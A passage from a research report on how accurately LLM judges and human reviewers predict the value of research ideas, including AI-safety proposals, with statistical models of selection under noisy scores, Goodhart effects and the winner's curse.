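For a filter, the average fall in scores matters less than whether the ideas with the best first scores also had the best results. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was -0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Combining the two groups gives about 0.02 (95% confidence interval -0.30 to 0.33), so the study is too small to rule out a predictive validity ρ of 0.3, the estimate for peer review in the previous section. But a laboratory choosing from the mixed pool by first scores would have picked mostly AI ideas, which turned out no better than the human ones and possibly worse.

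### Predicting which method will work

Experiments on AI methods often produce benchmark scores, which are a more objective target for forecasters than a reviewer's opinion. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from their descriptions, and asked forecasters which method won on most of the paper's benchmarks.

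They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. On 1,585 pairs with at least one method published after the model's training data ended, the model was right 77% of the time. On 45 NLP pairs, it was right 64% of the time, while the majority vote of five experts was right 49% of the time. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

That comparison involves few pairs, and the experts' majority was right on 22 of them, about as many as guessing would get. The experts also didn't agree much, with an average of 75% siding with the majority on a pair, compared with 69% for five people flipping coins.

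A paper usually reports that its own method beats the alternatives, so a model could often pick the winner just by recognising the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older method had won. They also had a model suggest other superficial clues, such as mathematical complexity, and tested 289 of them. For 34, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the clue pointed to the wrong answer.

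The test closest to filtering new proposals used unpublished projects from the execution study. The system predicted whether each new method would beat its baseline and was right on 21 of 33 pairs (64%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system can judge new ideas.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result with a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of methods from public NLP leaderboards, and it predicted the winner in 77% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61% for GPT-5. The training and test methods came from the same years and often the same leaderboards, which makes the task easier than forecasting future research. On 705 pairs from other fields, the best version of the small model scored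 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Those pairs included methods with closer results, so the change of field doesn't explain all of the drop.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to pick the more cited of two papers from the same field and period, given their titles and abstracts. The best of these models was right on 83% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 was right on 82% without special training.

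| Test | Outcome | Pairs | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, published methods | Benchmark results | 1,585 | 77% |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished projects | Benchmark results | 33 | 64% |
| Mule and colleagues, NLP | Benchmark results | 869 | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues, other fields | Benchmark results | 705 | 49% |
| Tong and colleagues, papers up to 2024 | Citations | 1,000 | 83% |
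| Tong and colleagues, papers from 2025 | Citations | 904 | 83% |

For these accuracies, all three teams showed each pair in both orders, because language models sometimes prefer whichever option comes first. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right option both times, so a model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, not 50%. Wen and colleagues describe untrained GPT-4.1 as no better than guessing because it scored about 52%, but under this scoring rule that result may reflect some real ability.

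In other ways the tests are easier than judging proposals. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, which nobody knows when a proposal is written. Tong and colleagues also used only pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations. If citations follow the lognormal curve that fits most fields, a judge with a ρ of just 0.5 would pick the more-cited paper in 83% of pairs where one paper had about 14 times as many citations as the other.

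Like the replication forecasts, these tests don't measure how much better the winner is, so a model could predict most winners and still miss the most valuable idea.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

Research ideas can be scored without carrying them out, by comparing them with papers that other researchers later published. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used this method to test an LLM judge. A model generated 200 ideas, half of them after searching papers published before June 2023 and half without searching. Jiang compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea that resembled none of them scored zero, and any other idea received the score of its highest-scoring match, based on the paper's citations and whether a leading conference had accepted it.

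The ideas based on a search scored 2.5 times as high on average, but the LLM judge rated the two groups nearly the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the search-based ideas, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (rank correlation -0.29). For the other 100 ideas, the correlation was -0.14 and not statistically significant.

Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but the measure is biased against novelty, because an unusual idea is less likely to resemble any published paper. An idea can also score highly by being close to a popular topic. The median search-based idea scored 0.403, and acceptance at a leading conference is worth 0.4, so citations add almost nothing to the typical score. It mostly depends on whether the idea resembles at least one paper from a leading conference.

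The experiment has other weaknesses. The model that generated the ideas had training data up to December 2023, so it may have seen papers from the first six months of the test period. Qwen3-32B was the only judge. Its overall scores had correlations of -0.08 and -0.12 with the later-paper scores in the two groups, which is consistent with no relationship. The firmer conclusion is that this judge's scores did not predict which ideas would resemble successful papers.

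### TASTE: judging AI safety proposals

Many questions in AI safety have no benchmark that could settle which proposal is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could instead predict which proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. The proposals had to suit a project for two fellows in Anthropic's four-month safety research fellowship.

#### From 80 proposals to three

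The process started with 93 proposals by human researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have motivated them, and Baig and colleagues added some of their own. After removing weak or repetitive questions, they had 45. For each question, the selection went as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 20 times with different background papers and wrote four proposals each time, making 80.
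2. An LLM judge kept the best of each four, leaving 20.
3. Another model scored the 20 by how closely they resembled the original human proposals.
4. An AI agent chose three that combined high scores with variety, with some human feedback.
5. A model expanded and shortened each of the three in ten different ways, and an LLM judge kept the best version.

The result was 135 proposals. Baig and colleagues found that similarity to human proposals was a useful sign of quality, but a laboratory exploring a new question would have no human proposals to compare with.

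Nobody rated the 77 proposals that each funnel rejected, so it's unclear how much the filtering helped. In a side test, reviewers preferred the funnel's proposals to proposals Claude Opus 4.6 wrote without the funnel only about half the time. But the reviewers agreed with each other only about half the time, so the test would have missed a real difference.

#### How much the researchers agreed

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

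| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement in general. Agreement was clearly above chance only for confident judgments after discussion, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging did not. For most pairs of proposals, though, one researcher's preference was almost no help in predicting another's.

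A model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what experiments would show or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
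| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and missing knowledge of earlier work account for 32% of the disagreements, and better preparation could prevent many of those. Another 23% come from different expectations about the facts, which an experiment might settle. A further 21% come from different priorities. More careful reading would not remove these disagreements, and a laboratory would have to decide what it wants from a proposal.

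#### The scores

The researchers gave 1,071 overall scores, counting those from before and after discussion separately.

| Score | Meaning | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typical idea from a language model | 145 |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model but weak for a human | 379 |
| 3 | Typical of a research fellow | 397 |
| 4 | A research fellow on a good day | 130 |
| 5 | An experienced full-time researcher | 20 |

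Just over half of the ratings were 3 or higher, so the researchers often judged these proposals comparable to those of junior colleagues. Fewer than 2% were a 5. The researchers agreed so little that a 5 from one of them does not establish that a proposal is exceptional.

The counts do not show whether the value of the proposals is heavy-tailed, because the scale does not specify how much more a 5 is worth than a 4. Proposals rated 5 would account for 8% of the total value if each step up the scale doubled a proposal's value, and 54% if each step multiplied it by ten.

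Baig and colleagues also tested two AI proposals in a real selection meeting in December 2025. They chose the two they considered best from 40 written by a different system, and edited the style slightly. The people at the meeting didn't know that a model had written them. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. The result also illustrates how poorly a careful human choice can predict the next group's opinion.

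#### The 92 selected pairs

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. They treated the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer.

Other researchers' scores agreed with that answer in 77% of the 85 pairs where the two proposals' scores differed. Baig and colleagues think this slightly understates human agreement, because for most pairs they had to combine scores from researchers who may have used the scale differently. But they tested the filters on the same judgments that produced the 77%, which could make that figure too high. Without the four proposals that appeared most often, agreement was about 70%. One researcher also supplied the answers counted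 as correct for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

#### How the models did

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Guessing would score 50% here, because Baig and colleagues averaged each model's results over both orders instead of requiring a correct answer in both.

Even Fable 5's 60% may be mostly luck. With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The 19 models averaged 52%, and their scores also had a standard deviation of about 5 points. There is some evidence that Fable 5 has real skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and it scored 62% without the four most common proposals. A larger test is needed to confirm that skill.

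As with funded grants, earlier selection may also have made the judges look worse than they are. Models had already chosen which proposals to keep, so the remaining ones probably differed less in the qualities that models can recognise.

When two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. This weakness is especially relevant to a laboratory that requests many proposals on the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. Hiding the question improved the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

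The models' choices also seemed to depend on the wrong features. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models tended to prefer the proposal they rated as more important, but those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to choose the proposal that the models rated as more novel (correlations between 0.36 and 0.51) and less tractable. Similarly, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that LLM-written paper reviews concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty compared with expert reviews.

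A laboratory could therefore use a model's novelty rating to predict what safety researchers will like. It is less clear whether it should, because ideas that resembled successful papers tended to get lower novelty ratings in Jiang's experiment. The researchers may be right to value novelty in a young field, or they may share the weakness that Jiang attributes to LLM judges. Neither experiment can show which is true, since one measured opinions and the other measured resemblance to published work.

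### Converting pairwise accuracy to a correlation

To compare these results with peer review or drug screening, it helps to convert pairwise accuracy into ρ. Suppose that a judge's scores and the true values are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that someone draws two proposals at random. The difference between their scores and the difference between their values then also have correlation ρ. The judge picks the better proposal when both differences have the same sign, which happens with probability

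a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Solving for ρ gives

ρ = sin(π(a - 1/2))

The formula still works if value is lognormal, because taking logarithms does not change which of two proposals is better. In that case, ρ is the correlation with log value.

An accuracy of 60% converts to a ρ of 0.31, and 77% converts to 0.75. The researchers' initial agreement of 53% converts to 0.09. The formula does not apply directly to the accuracies reported by Wen and colleagues, Mule and colleagues or Tong and colleagues, because they counted any answer that changed with the order of the options as wrong.

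The TASTE figures are too high for ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues kept only clear-cut pairs. Larger differences are easier to see. Mule and colleagues' model was 71% accurate on close pairs and about 85% accurate on pairs that were further apart. Based on the score counts above, only about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs of ratings would differ by two points or more, so the last column of the table estimates ρ assuming that the benchmark contains only the quarter of pairs with the largest differences.

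| Result on TASTE | Accuracy | ρ if pairs are random | ρ if pairs are the clearest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 60% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Researchers, without the four most common proposals | 70% | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Researchers, all pairs | 77% | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the best model's accuracy is about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a ρ from 0 to 0.59 even before the correction for clear-cut pairs.

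All of these figures measure agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. Researchers whose scores correlate at 0.75 could still share mistaken taste. Suppose the researchers' preferred answers have a ρ of 0.3 with true value, as peer review has with citations, and a model tracks value only by imitating them. A model with a correlation of 0.31 with their answers would then have a ρ of only about 0.09 with value. It could do better if it noticed something the researchers missed, but TASTE would count that as an error.

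## How hard to filter when the evaluator makes mistakes

In the evidence so far, estimates of predictive validity ρ range from about zero to 0.75, and those of the log-spread σ of value from about 1 to nearly 3. Two formulas, derived for this report rather than taken from published work, convert these numbers into a selection rule. They assume that value is lognormal and that scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ with log value.

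### How much value passes the filter

Let m be the mean value of all proposals and s a proposal's score, in standard deviations above the average score. Among proposals with the same score, log value is normal. Its mean is ρσs above the overall mean, and its variance is σ²(1 - ρ²). The expected value of a proposal with score s is therefore

E[V | s] = m × exp(ρσs - (ρσ)²/2)

These expected values are themselves lognormal, with a log-spread of ρσ. The formula for the share held by the top few therefore still works if ρσ replaces σ. The best-scored fraction p of proposals holds this share of all value:

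Φ(ρσ - z_p)

The table uses σ = 2 and compares an evaluator about as accurate as peer review (ρ = 0.3) with a very good one (ρ = 0.75).

| Selection fraction p | Share of all value, ρ = 0.3 | Share of all value, ρ = 0.75 | Average value of accepted ideas, ρ = 0.3 | Average value of accepted ideas, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 93% | 1.5m | 1.9m |
| 10% | 25% | 59% | 2.5m | 5.9m |
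| 1% | 4% | 20% | 4.2m | 20m |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% | 6.4m | 56m |

A perfect evaluator that accepted 1% would capture 37% of the value, about nine times as much as the weaker evaluator.

The average value of accepted ideas depends on ρ and σ only through their product, so a heavier tail and a better evaluator raise it in the same way. If ideas had only the spread of citations within a field (σ = 1.14), the weaker evaluator's top 1% would hold 2.4% of the value. As in drug screening, a small gain in accuracy can replace a large increase in the number of candidates. With ρ = 0.3 and p = 1%, generating ten times as many proposals for the same number of places raises the average from 4.2m to 6.4m. Raising ρ to 0.4 instead has almost the same effect.

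### When an idea is worth carrying out

If carrying out an idea costs c, it is worthwhile when the expected value exceeds c. Setting the two equal and solving for the score gives the break-even point:

z* = ln(c/m)/(ρσ) + ρσ/2

A laboratory with enough money should carry out every idea that scores above z*. The net gain in the table is the value of those ideas minus their cost, divided by the number of proposals generated.

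| Cost of carrying out an idea | Share to carry out, ρσ = 0.6 | Share to carry out, ρσ = 1.5 | Net gain, ρσ = 0.6 | Net gain, ρσ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1m | Nearly all | 78% | 0.90m | 0.91m |
| m | 38% | 23% | 0.24m | 0.55m |
| 3m | 1.7% | 6.9% | 0.01m | 0.30m |
| 10m | 0.002% | 1.1% | Almost nothing | 0.10m |

A better evaluator leads the laboratory to carry out fewer ideas when execution is cheap and more when it is expensive, because the laboratory's default depends on the cost. At a cost of 0.1m, an idea the laboratory knows nothing about is worth trying, and only convincing evidence that it is bad justifies rejecting it. A weak evaluator almost never provides such evidence. At a cost of 3m, an unknown idea is not worth trying, and a weak evaluator rarely provides enough evidence to change that.

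The second effect has a limit. At a cost of 3m, the share of ideas worth carrying out peaks at 6.9%, when ρσ is about 1.5. It falls if ρσ rises further, because when ideas are very unequal and the score is very informative, most of the value can be traced to even fewer ideas.

The table also shows when improving the evaluator is worthwhile. The better evaluator adds about 1% to the net gain at a cost of 0.1m, but multiplies it by more than 20 at a cost of 3m.

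The rule is hard to apply with a weak evaluator because the laboratory has to know m. If ρσ = 0.6 and each project costs 3m, a laboratory that overestimates m by a factor of two will carry out 16% of its ideas instead of 1.7%, and lose 0.14m per proposal instead of gaining 0.01m. If it underestimates m by the same factor, it will carry out only 0.05%. Errors this large are likely, since at σ = 2 an estimate of m from the average of 100 randomly chosen projects has a standard error of 73%.

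Many laboratories lack the money or equipment to carry out every idea that scores above z*. Capacity then determines p, and the break-even score is only a minimum. How to judge a filter depends on which limit applies. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026), for instance, separately measures how many working antibodies a filter keeps at a fixed testing budget and at a fixed false positive rate.

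Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, proved that if the number of places is fixed, shrinking all of an evaluator's errors by the same proportion never makes the accepted group worse, however the errors are related to value. If the passing score is fixed instead, larger errors can raise the average value of the accepted group even though they lead to worse decisions. For example, if values are normally distributed, a lenient filter might accept 85% of ideas when it makes no errors. Independent errors about 0.7 times as spread out as the values reduce the accepted share to 80% and slightly raise the average value of accepted ideas, but the total gain above the threshold falls by about 5%. A laboratory that judged its filter by the average result of the projects it ran would think the filter had improved.

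### Why winning proposals disappoint

The winner's curse affects even an evaluator with no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85. With 1,000 such options, it will average about 3.2.

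The disappointment is smaller when the true values are far apart, because the best option is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the numbers in their simulation of this effect, but the pattern remained.

The remedy is shrinkage, or moving each estimate towards the average of all options. If estimates equal true values plus independent normal errors, the best guess keeps a fraction ρ² of an option's estimated lead over the average, which is 9% at ρ = 0.3 and 56% at ρ = 0.75. For lognormal value, the same rule applies to the logarithms. At σ = 2, an idea that a reviewer rates at 100 times the value of the median proposal is rated at 13.5 times the mean. After shrinkage, its expected value is 1.3 times the mean at ρ = 0.3 and 4.3 times the mean at ρ = 0.75.

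Even after shrinkage, most chosen projects will do worse than expected. At ρ = 0.3, a proposal that just reaches the top 1% of scores has an expected value of 3.4m but a 62% chance of being worth less than m. Its expected value is high because it has a small chance of a very large success. A run of disappointing projects is therefore only weak evidence that the filter doesn't work.

If the evaluator is equally accurate about all proposals, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their ranking. The ranking can change if some proposals are harder to judge, perhaps because they are unusual. The table shows expected values at σ = 2 for a proposal the evaluator judges at ρ = 0.3 and one it judges at ρ = 0.75.

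| Score | Hard to judge (ρ = 0.3) | Easy to judge (ρ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.84m | 0.32m |
| One standard deviation above average | 1.5m | 1.5m |
| Two standard deviations above average | 2.8m | 6.5m |

A mediocre score is weaker evidence against a proposal that is hard to judge, which may still be exceptional, than against one that is easy to judge. The laboratory should therefore prefer hard-to-judge proposals among those with mediocre scores, and easy-to-judge ones among those with high scores.

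Shrinkage requires estimates of σ and ρ. A company that has run thousands of similar tests can get them from its own records, but a laboratory that has carried out only a few dozen proposals has to guess both. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a new shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

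### When errors have heavier tails than value

In the base case, stricter selection always raises the average value of accepted ideas. That depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a score that equals true value plus an independent error, and proved two results about what happens as the passing score rises without limit:

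- If the error has a heavy tail, and the tail of value is sufficiently lighter, the average value of accepted ideas falls back to the average of all ideas.
- If the tail of the error falls off faster than any exponential, as in a normal distribution, and value has no upper limit, the average value of accepted ideas grows without limit.

An extreme score can come from exceptional value, an exceptional error, or a moderate amount of both. Suppose the score is the sum of value and error, both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A score of 6 is then about 8,000 times as likely to come from 3 of each as from an error of 6 and an average value, so strict selection still finds good ideas. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score is most likely to come from a single huge error, which can happen to any idea, good or bad.

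The next table compares two evaluators whose scores each have a correlation of 0.71 with the ideas' value, which is normally distributed. One evaluator's errors are also normally distributed, while the other's follow a Student's t-distribution with a tail index of 3. Each entry is the average value of accepted ideas, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Share accepted | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
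|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.02% | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The two evaluators do not visibly differ at 6%, but at 0.1% the second one's gain is less than half of what it was at 6%. The correlation therefore does not show how strict a filter can safely be.

A heavy tail of value can protect against this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when value and error both follow power laws, a score remains an excellent guide to value among the top candidates if value has the heavier tail. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the score and value become negatively correlated among those candidates. In one of their examples, with an almost perfect score, this problem appeared only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

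They also suggest a much stricter limit: it can be counterproductive to accept less than the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9, or less than the top 14% at 0.99. That limit assumes that errors follow a power law and that no idea can be worth more than twice the average, so it is a poor guide when the best ideas are worth many times the average. Even when the correlation among accepted ideas is negative, those ideas are on average at least as valuable as a random group, as long as errors are independent of value.

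Heavy-tailed value does not ensure that extreme selection helps if the evaluator's errors are also multiplicative. A reviewer's estimates might usually be within a factor of three of an idea's true value but occasionally be off by a factor of a billion. Such errors are heavy-tailed even on the log scale, where lognormal value has only a normal tail. Extreme selection then gains nothing, even at σ = 2.

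Scoring proposals from 1 to 10 doesn't help either. It caps the scores but doesn't change the order, so the same proposals still come first. How well the filter works depends on how many of those proposals are at the top because of an error.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained to score text as people would. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too. But these were small models from 2024 or earlier, and the tests did not involve research proposals.

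### When errors depend on the idea

The strongest objection to these theorems is that real errors are not independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues accept. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising too hard for a reward model's score makes the results worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because the errors depend on value.

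They also give an example in which light-tailed errors still ruin the filter. Value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 about ordinary ideas, those within one standard deviation of the mean, and judges all other ideas perfectly. At a passing score of 3, about 5% of ideas pass, and 97% of those are ordinary ideas that the evaluator overrated. The average value of the ideas that pass is 0.34. If the evaluator made errors just as large about every idea, the best-scored 5% would average 0.91.

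Making the evaluator more accurate about exceptional ideas therefore made the filter much worse, because an idea worth 2 can no longer get a lucky score of 4, but a mediocre idea still can. This is consistent with Lu and Smits, whose result covers only a proportional reduction in all errors. When a laboratory improves its evaluator, the effect on the filter depends on which errors become smaller.

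Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, replied to the objection by dropping the assumption that value and error are independent in two cases. In the first, value and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. Strict selection still works, and the average value of accepted ideas rises in proportion to the passing score. Under joint normality, this only requires the score and value to be positively correlated. The paper makes the stronger assumption that value varies more than error, which would exclude an evaluator with independent errors and ρ = 0.3, whose errors have about ten times the variance of value.

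In the second case, the errors follow a power law and tend to be larger for worse ideas. As selection gets stricter, the average value of accepted ideas falls to zero, the lowest value possible in the example, so strict selection is much worse than choosing at random. Dependence between errors and value therefore does not fix the filter, and can make it harmful rather than just useless.

Majka and El-Mhamdi found that average value falls faster as the passing score rises if the errors have a lighter tail. This is because fewer ideas pass a given score when the tail is lighter. Once selection is strict, halving the fraction of ideas selected, p, halves the average value whether the tail is lighter or heavier.

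El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse example, in which value has no lower limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance for every idea, but their tails are heavier for worse ideas. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of accepted ideas falls without limit.

These examples establish what is possible, not what is common. The peer-review evidence is too mixed to settle which kind of dependence is realistic.

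### Persuasive but worthless proposals

A few persuasive but worthless proposals can ruin a filter, just as false scores can in virtual screening. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is worthless but so persuasive that it scores higher than every genuine one. The table shows the result at σ = 2, where m is now the mean value of the genuine proposals.

| Selection fraction | Worthless share of accepted proposals | Average value, ρ = 0.3 | Average value, ρ = 0.75 |
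|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.5m | 5.8m |
| 1% | 10% | 3.9m | 19m |
| 0.5% | 20% | 4.0m | 25m |
| 0.2% | 50% | 3.2m | 28m |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best selection fraction is now about 0.5% for the weaker evaluator and 0.25% for the better one. Accepting a smaller fraction lowers the average, and at 0.1% the laboratory gets nothing.

Ordinary validation would probably miss the problem, because a test set of 200 proposals has an 82% chance of containing none of the persuasive ones.

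A laboratory with room for only 0.1% of its proposals could guard against persuasive ones by choosing at random among the top 1%. With persuasive proposals in the pool, it would then get an average of 3.9m at ρ = 0.3 or 19m at ρ = 0.75, instead of nothing. Without them, the precaution would reduce the average from 6.4m to 4.2m at ρ = 0.3, a loss of about a third, and from 56m to 20m at ρ = 0.75, a loss of nearly two thirds. If the evaluator is good, it may therefore be better to have someone check why the top proposals scored so highly.

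Worthless but persuasive proposals can make up most of the top scorers even if they don't outscore every genuine one. If 1% of proposals are worthless but score, on average, two standard deviations above the genuine proposals' mean, they make up 27% of proposals scoring more than 2.33 standard deviations above that mean, 58% of those above 3.09, and 88% of those above 4.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which selecting on a measure can weaken its connection to the goal. The regressional kind is the winner's curse. In the extremal kind, very high scores occur in circumstances where the usual relationship between score and value breaks down. In the causal kind, someone changes the score without changing what it is supposed to measure. In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals exploits the measure.

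Rewriting a proposal until it scores well is an example of the causal kind. Suppose wording accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, and an author writes 100 versions of one idea and submits the one the evaluator will score highest. The score rises by about 1.1 standard deviations, and the chance of passing a 1% filter rises from 1% to about 9%, although the idea is the same. The ranking changes little if every author does this equally, but if only some do, the filter partly selects for rewriting.

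### How many ideas to try

So far, each successful idea has added its own value. Sometimes only the best result counts, as when a company will launch just one of several product designs. In 2001 Dahan and Mendelson worked out how many designs to test in that case. As de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, restate their result, the best number of tests with a thin tail is

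n* = b/c

where c is the cost of a test and b sets the scale of the designs' profits. With a tail index of α, it is

n* = [(b/(αc)) × Γ(1 - 1/α)]^(α/(α - 1))

Γ is the gamma function, which here takes values between 1.3 and 2.7. Both formulas assume that testing stops when the expected improvement in the best result no longer covers the cost of another test. This happens much later with a heavy tail. The table uses b = 100c.

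| Tail | Best number of tests | Effect on total spending if the cost of a test halves |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | 100 | No change |
| α = 3 | About 300 | Up 41% |
| α = 2 | About 7,900 | Doubles |
| α = 1.5 | About 5.7 million | Quadruples |

If the value of ideas is heavy-tailed, a laboratory should therefore increase its testing budget when tests become cheaper. The numbers in the lower rows are unrealistic because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of independent, equally promising ideas, but AI-generated ideas often repeat each other.

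*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) simulated research projects as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 lognormal payoffs (σ = 2.3). Hitting the same payoff twice earned nothing extra. At $6,000 per throw, the average profit over 40 boards had one peak at 20 throws and a higher one at 50. These peaks are probably accidents of the sample, since an exact calculation for the same distribution gives a single peak at about 85 throws. With such unequal payoffs, even 40 repetitions of the whole research programme were too few to find the most profitable number of projects.

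De Treville and colleagues applied the theory to the records of a venture capital firm. Over 11 years, the firm received 3,631 deals, considered about 766 of them interesting, evaluated about 700 and invested in 35. It turned away the other 66 interesting deals because it lacked the staff to evaluate them. The researchers estimated a tail index of 2.5 from the proceeds of stock market listings. At that index, evaluating the 66 extra deals should raise the value of the portfolio by about 3.7%. For an average US fund, the gain would be more than $5 million, and the extra staff would cost less than $500,000.

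They also considered passing 30% of deals at the first screen instead of 20%. Even if the additional deals were only a quarter as likely to be exceptional, the portfolio would gain 4.8%, or about $7 million. The extra evaluations would cost $1 million to $2 million, at their estimate of $3,000 to $6,000 each.

The calculation assumes that the firm can recognise the best deals once it evaluates them. In a simulation with noisy evaluations, the gain from the 66 deals fell only from 3.6% to 3.5%. But the simulated evaluators were usually within a factor of 1.4 of a deal's true value, far more accurate than any reviewer of research proposals appears to be. So the case for a lenient first screen is strong only if a much better test follows it.

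### Cheap pilots before full trials

A laboratory can judge ideas more accurately by running a small pilot of each promising one. The following example assumes 10,000 proposals with σ = 2, a budget for 100 full trials, and pilots that each cost 5% of a full trial. It also assumes that combining the pilot's result with the first score raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Ideas piloted | Full trials | Share of all value captured |
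|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.2% |
| 500 | 75 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 7.1% |
| 1,600 | 20 | 4.4% |

Spending a quarter of the budget on pilots nearly doubles the value captured, even though the laboratory completes fewer projects. If the laboratory spends four-fifths of the budget on pilots, it loses this advantage because it can no longer afford to carry out many of the good ideas it finds.

The gain depends on how much the pilots add to the first score. If they raised ρ only to 0.4, the plan with 500 pilots would capture 4.9%, hardly more than with no pilots. Pilots may add that little if the same evaluator judges them in the same way.

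Running trials in stages can also help when there is no better test. Scherer calculated the most profitable plan for a problem that needs one success, when each trial has a 1% chance of succeeding. Trials within a stage run at the same time, and work stops after the first stage with a success.

| Stages | Maximum number of trials | Chance of success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.0 years |
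| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.9 years |

The two-stage plan uses only about 123 trials on average, because it often succeeds in the first stage. It is much more profitable than the single-stage plan, but third and fourth stages add little. When several successes are valuable, there is less reason to stop early, so staging saves less.

Scherer's calculation assumes that nobody learns from failed trials. If they do, staging is more attractive. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) models the choice between parallel and sequential testing. It finds that parallel testing is faster but needs more tests, because designers cannot use one result to choose the next test. Parallel testing also becomes less attractive when the tests are imperfect.

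## What this implies for AI-generated alignment proposals

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as intended. A laboratory can easily estimate the cost of trying an alignment proposal, but not the other quantities that determine how strictly it should select proposals.

### How much alignment ideas differ in value

Nobody has directly measured how much the value of alignment ideas varies. To do that, someone would have to carry out a randomly chosen set of ideas, including unpromising ones, and wait to see which made AI systems safer. The automated alignment researchers' scores cover only ideas aimed at benchmarks, and the TASTE ratings are opinions on a five-point scale.

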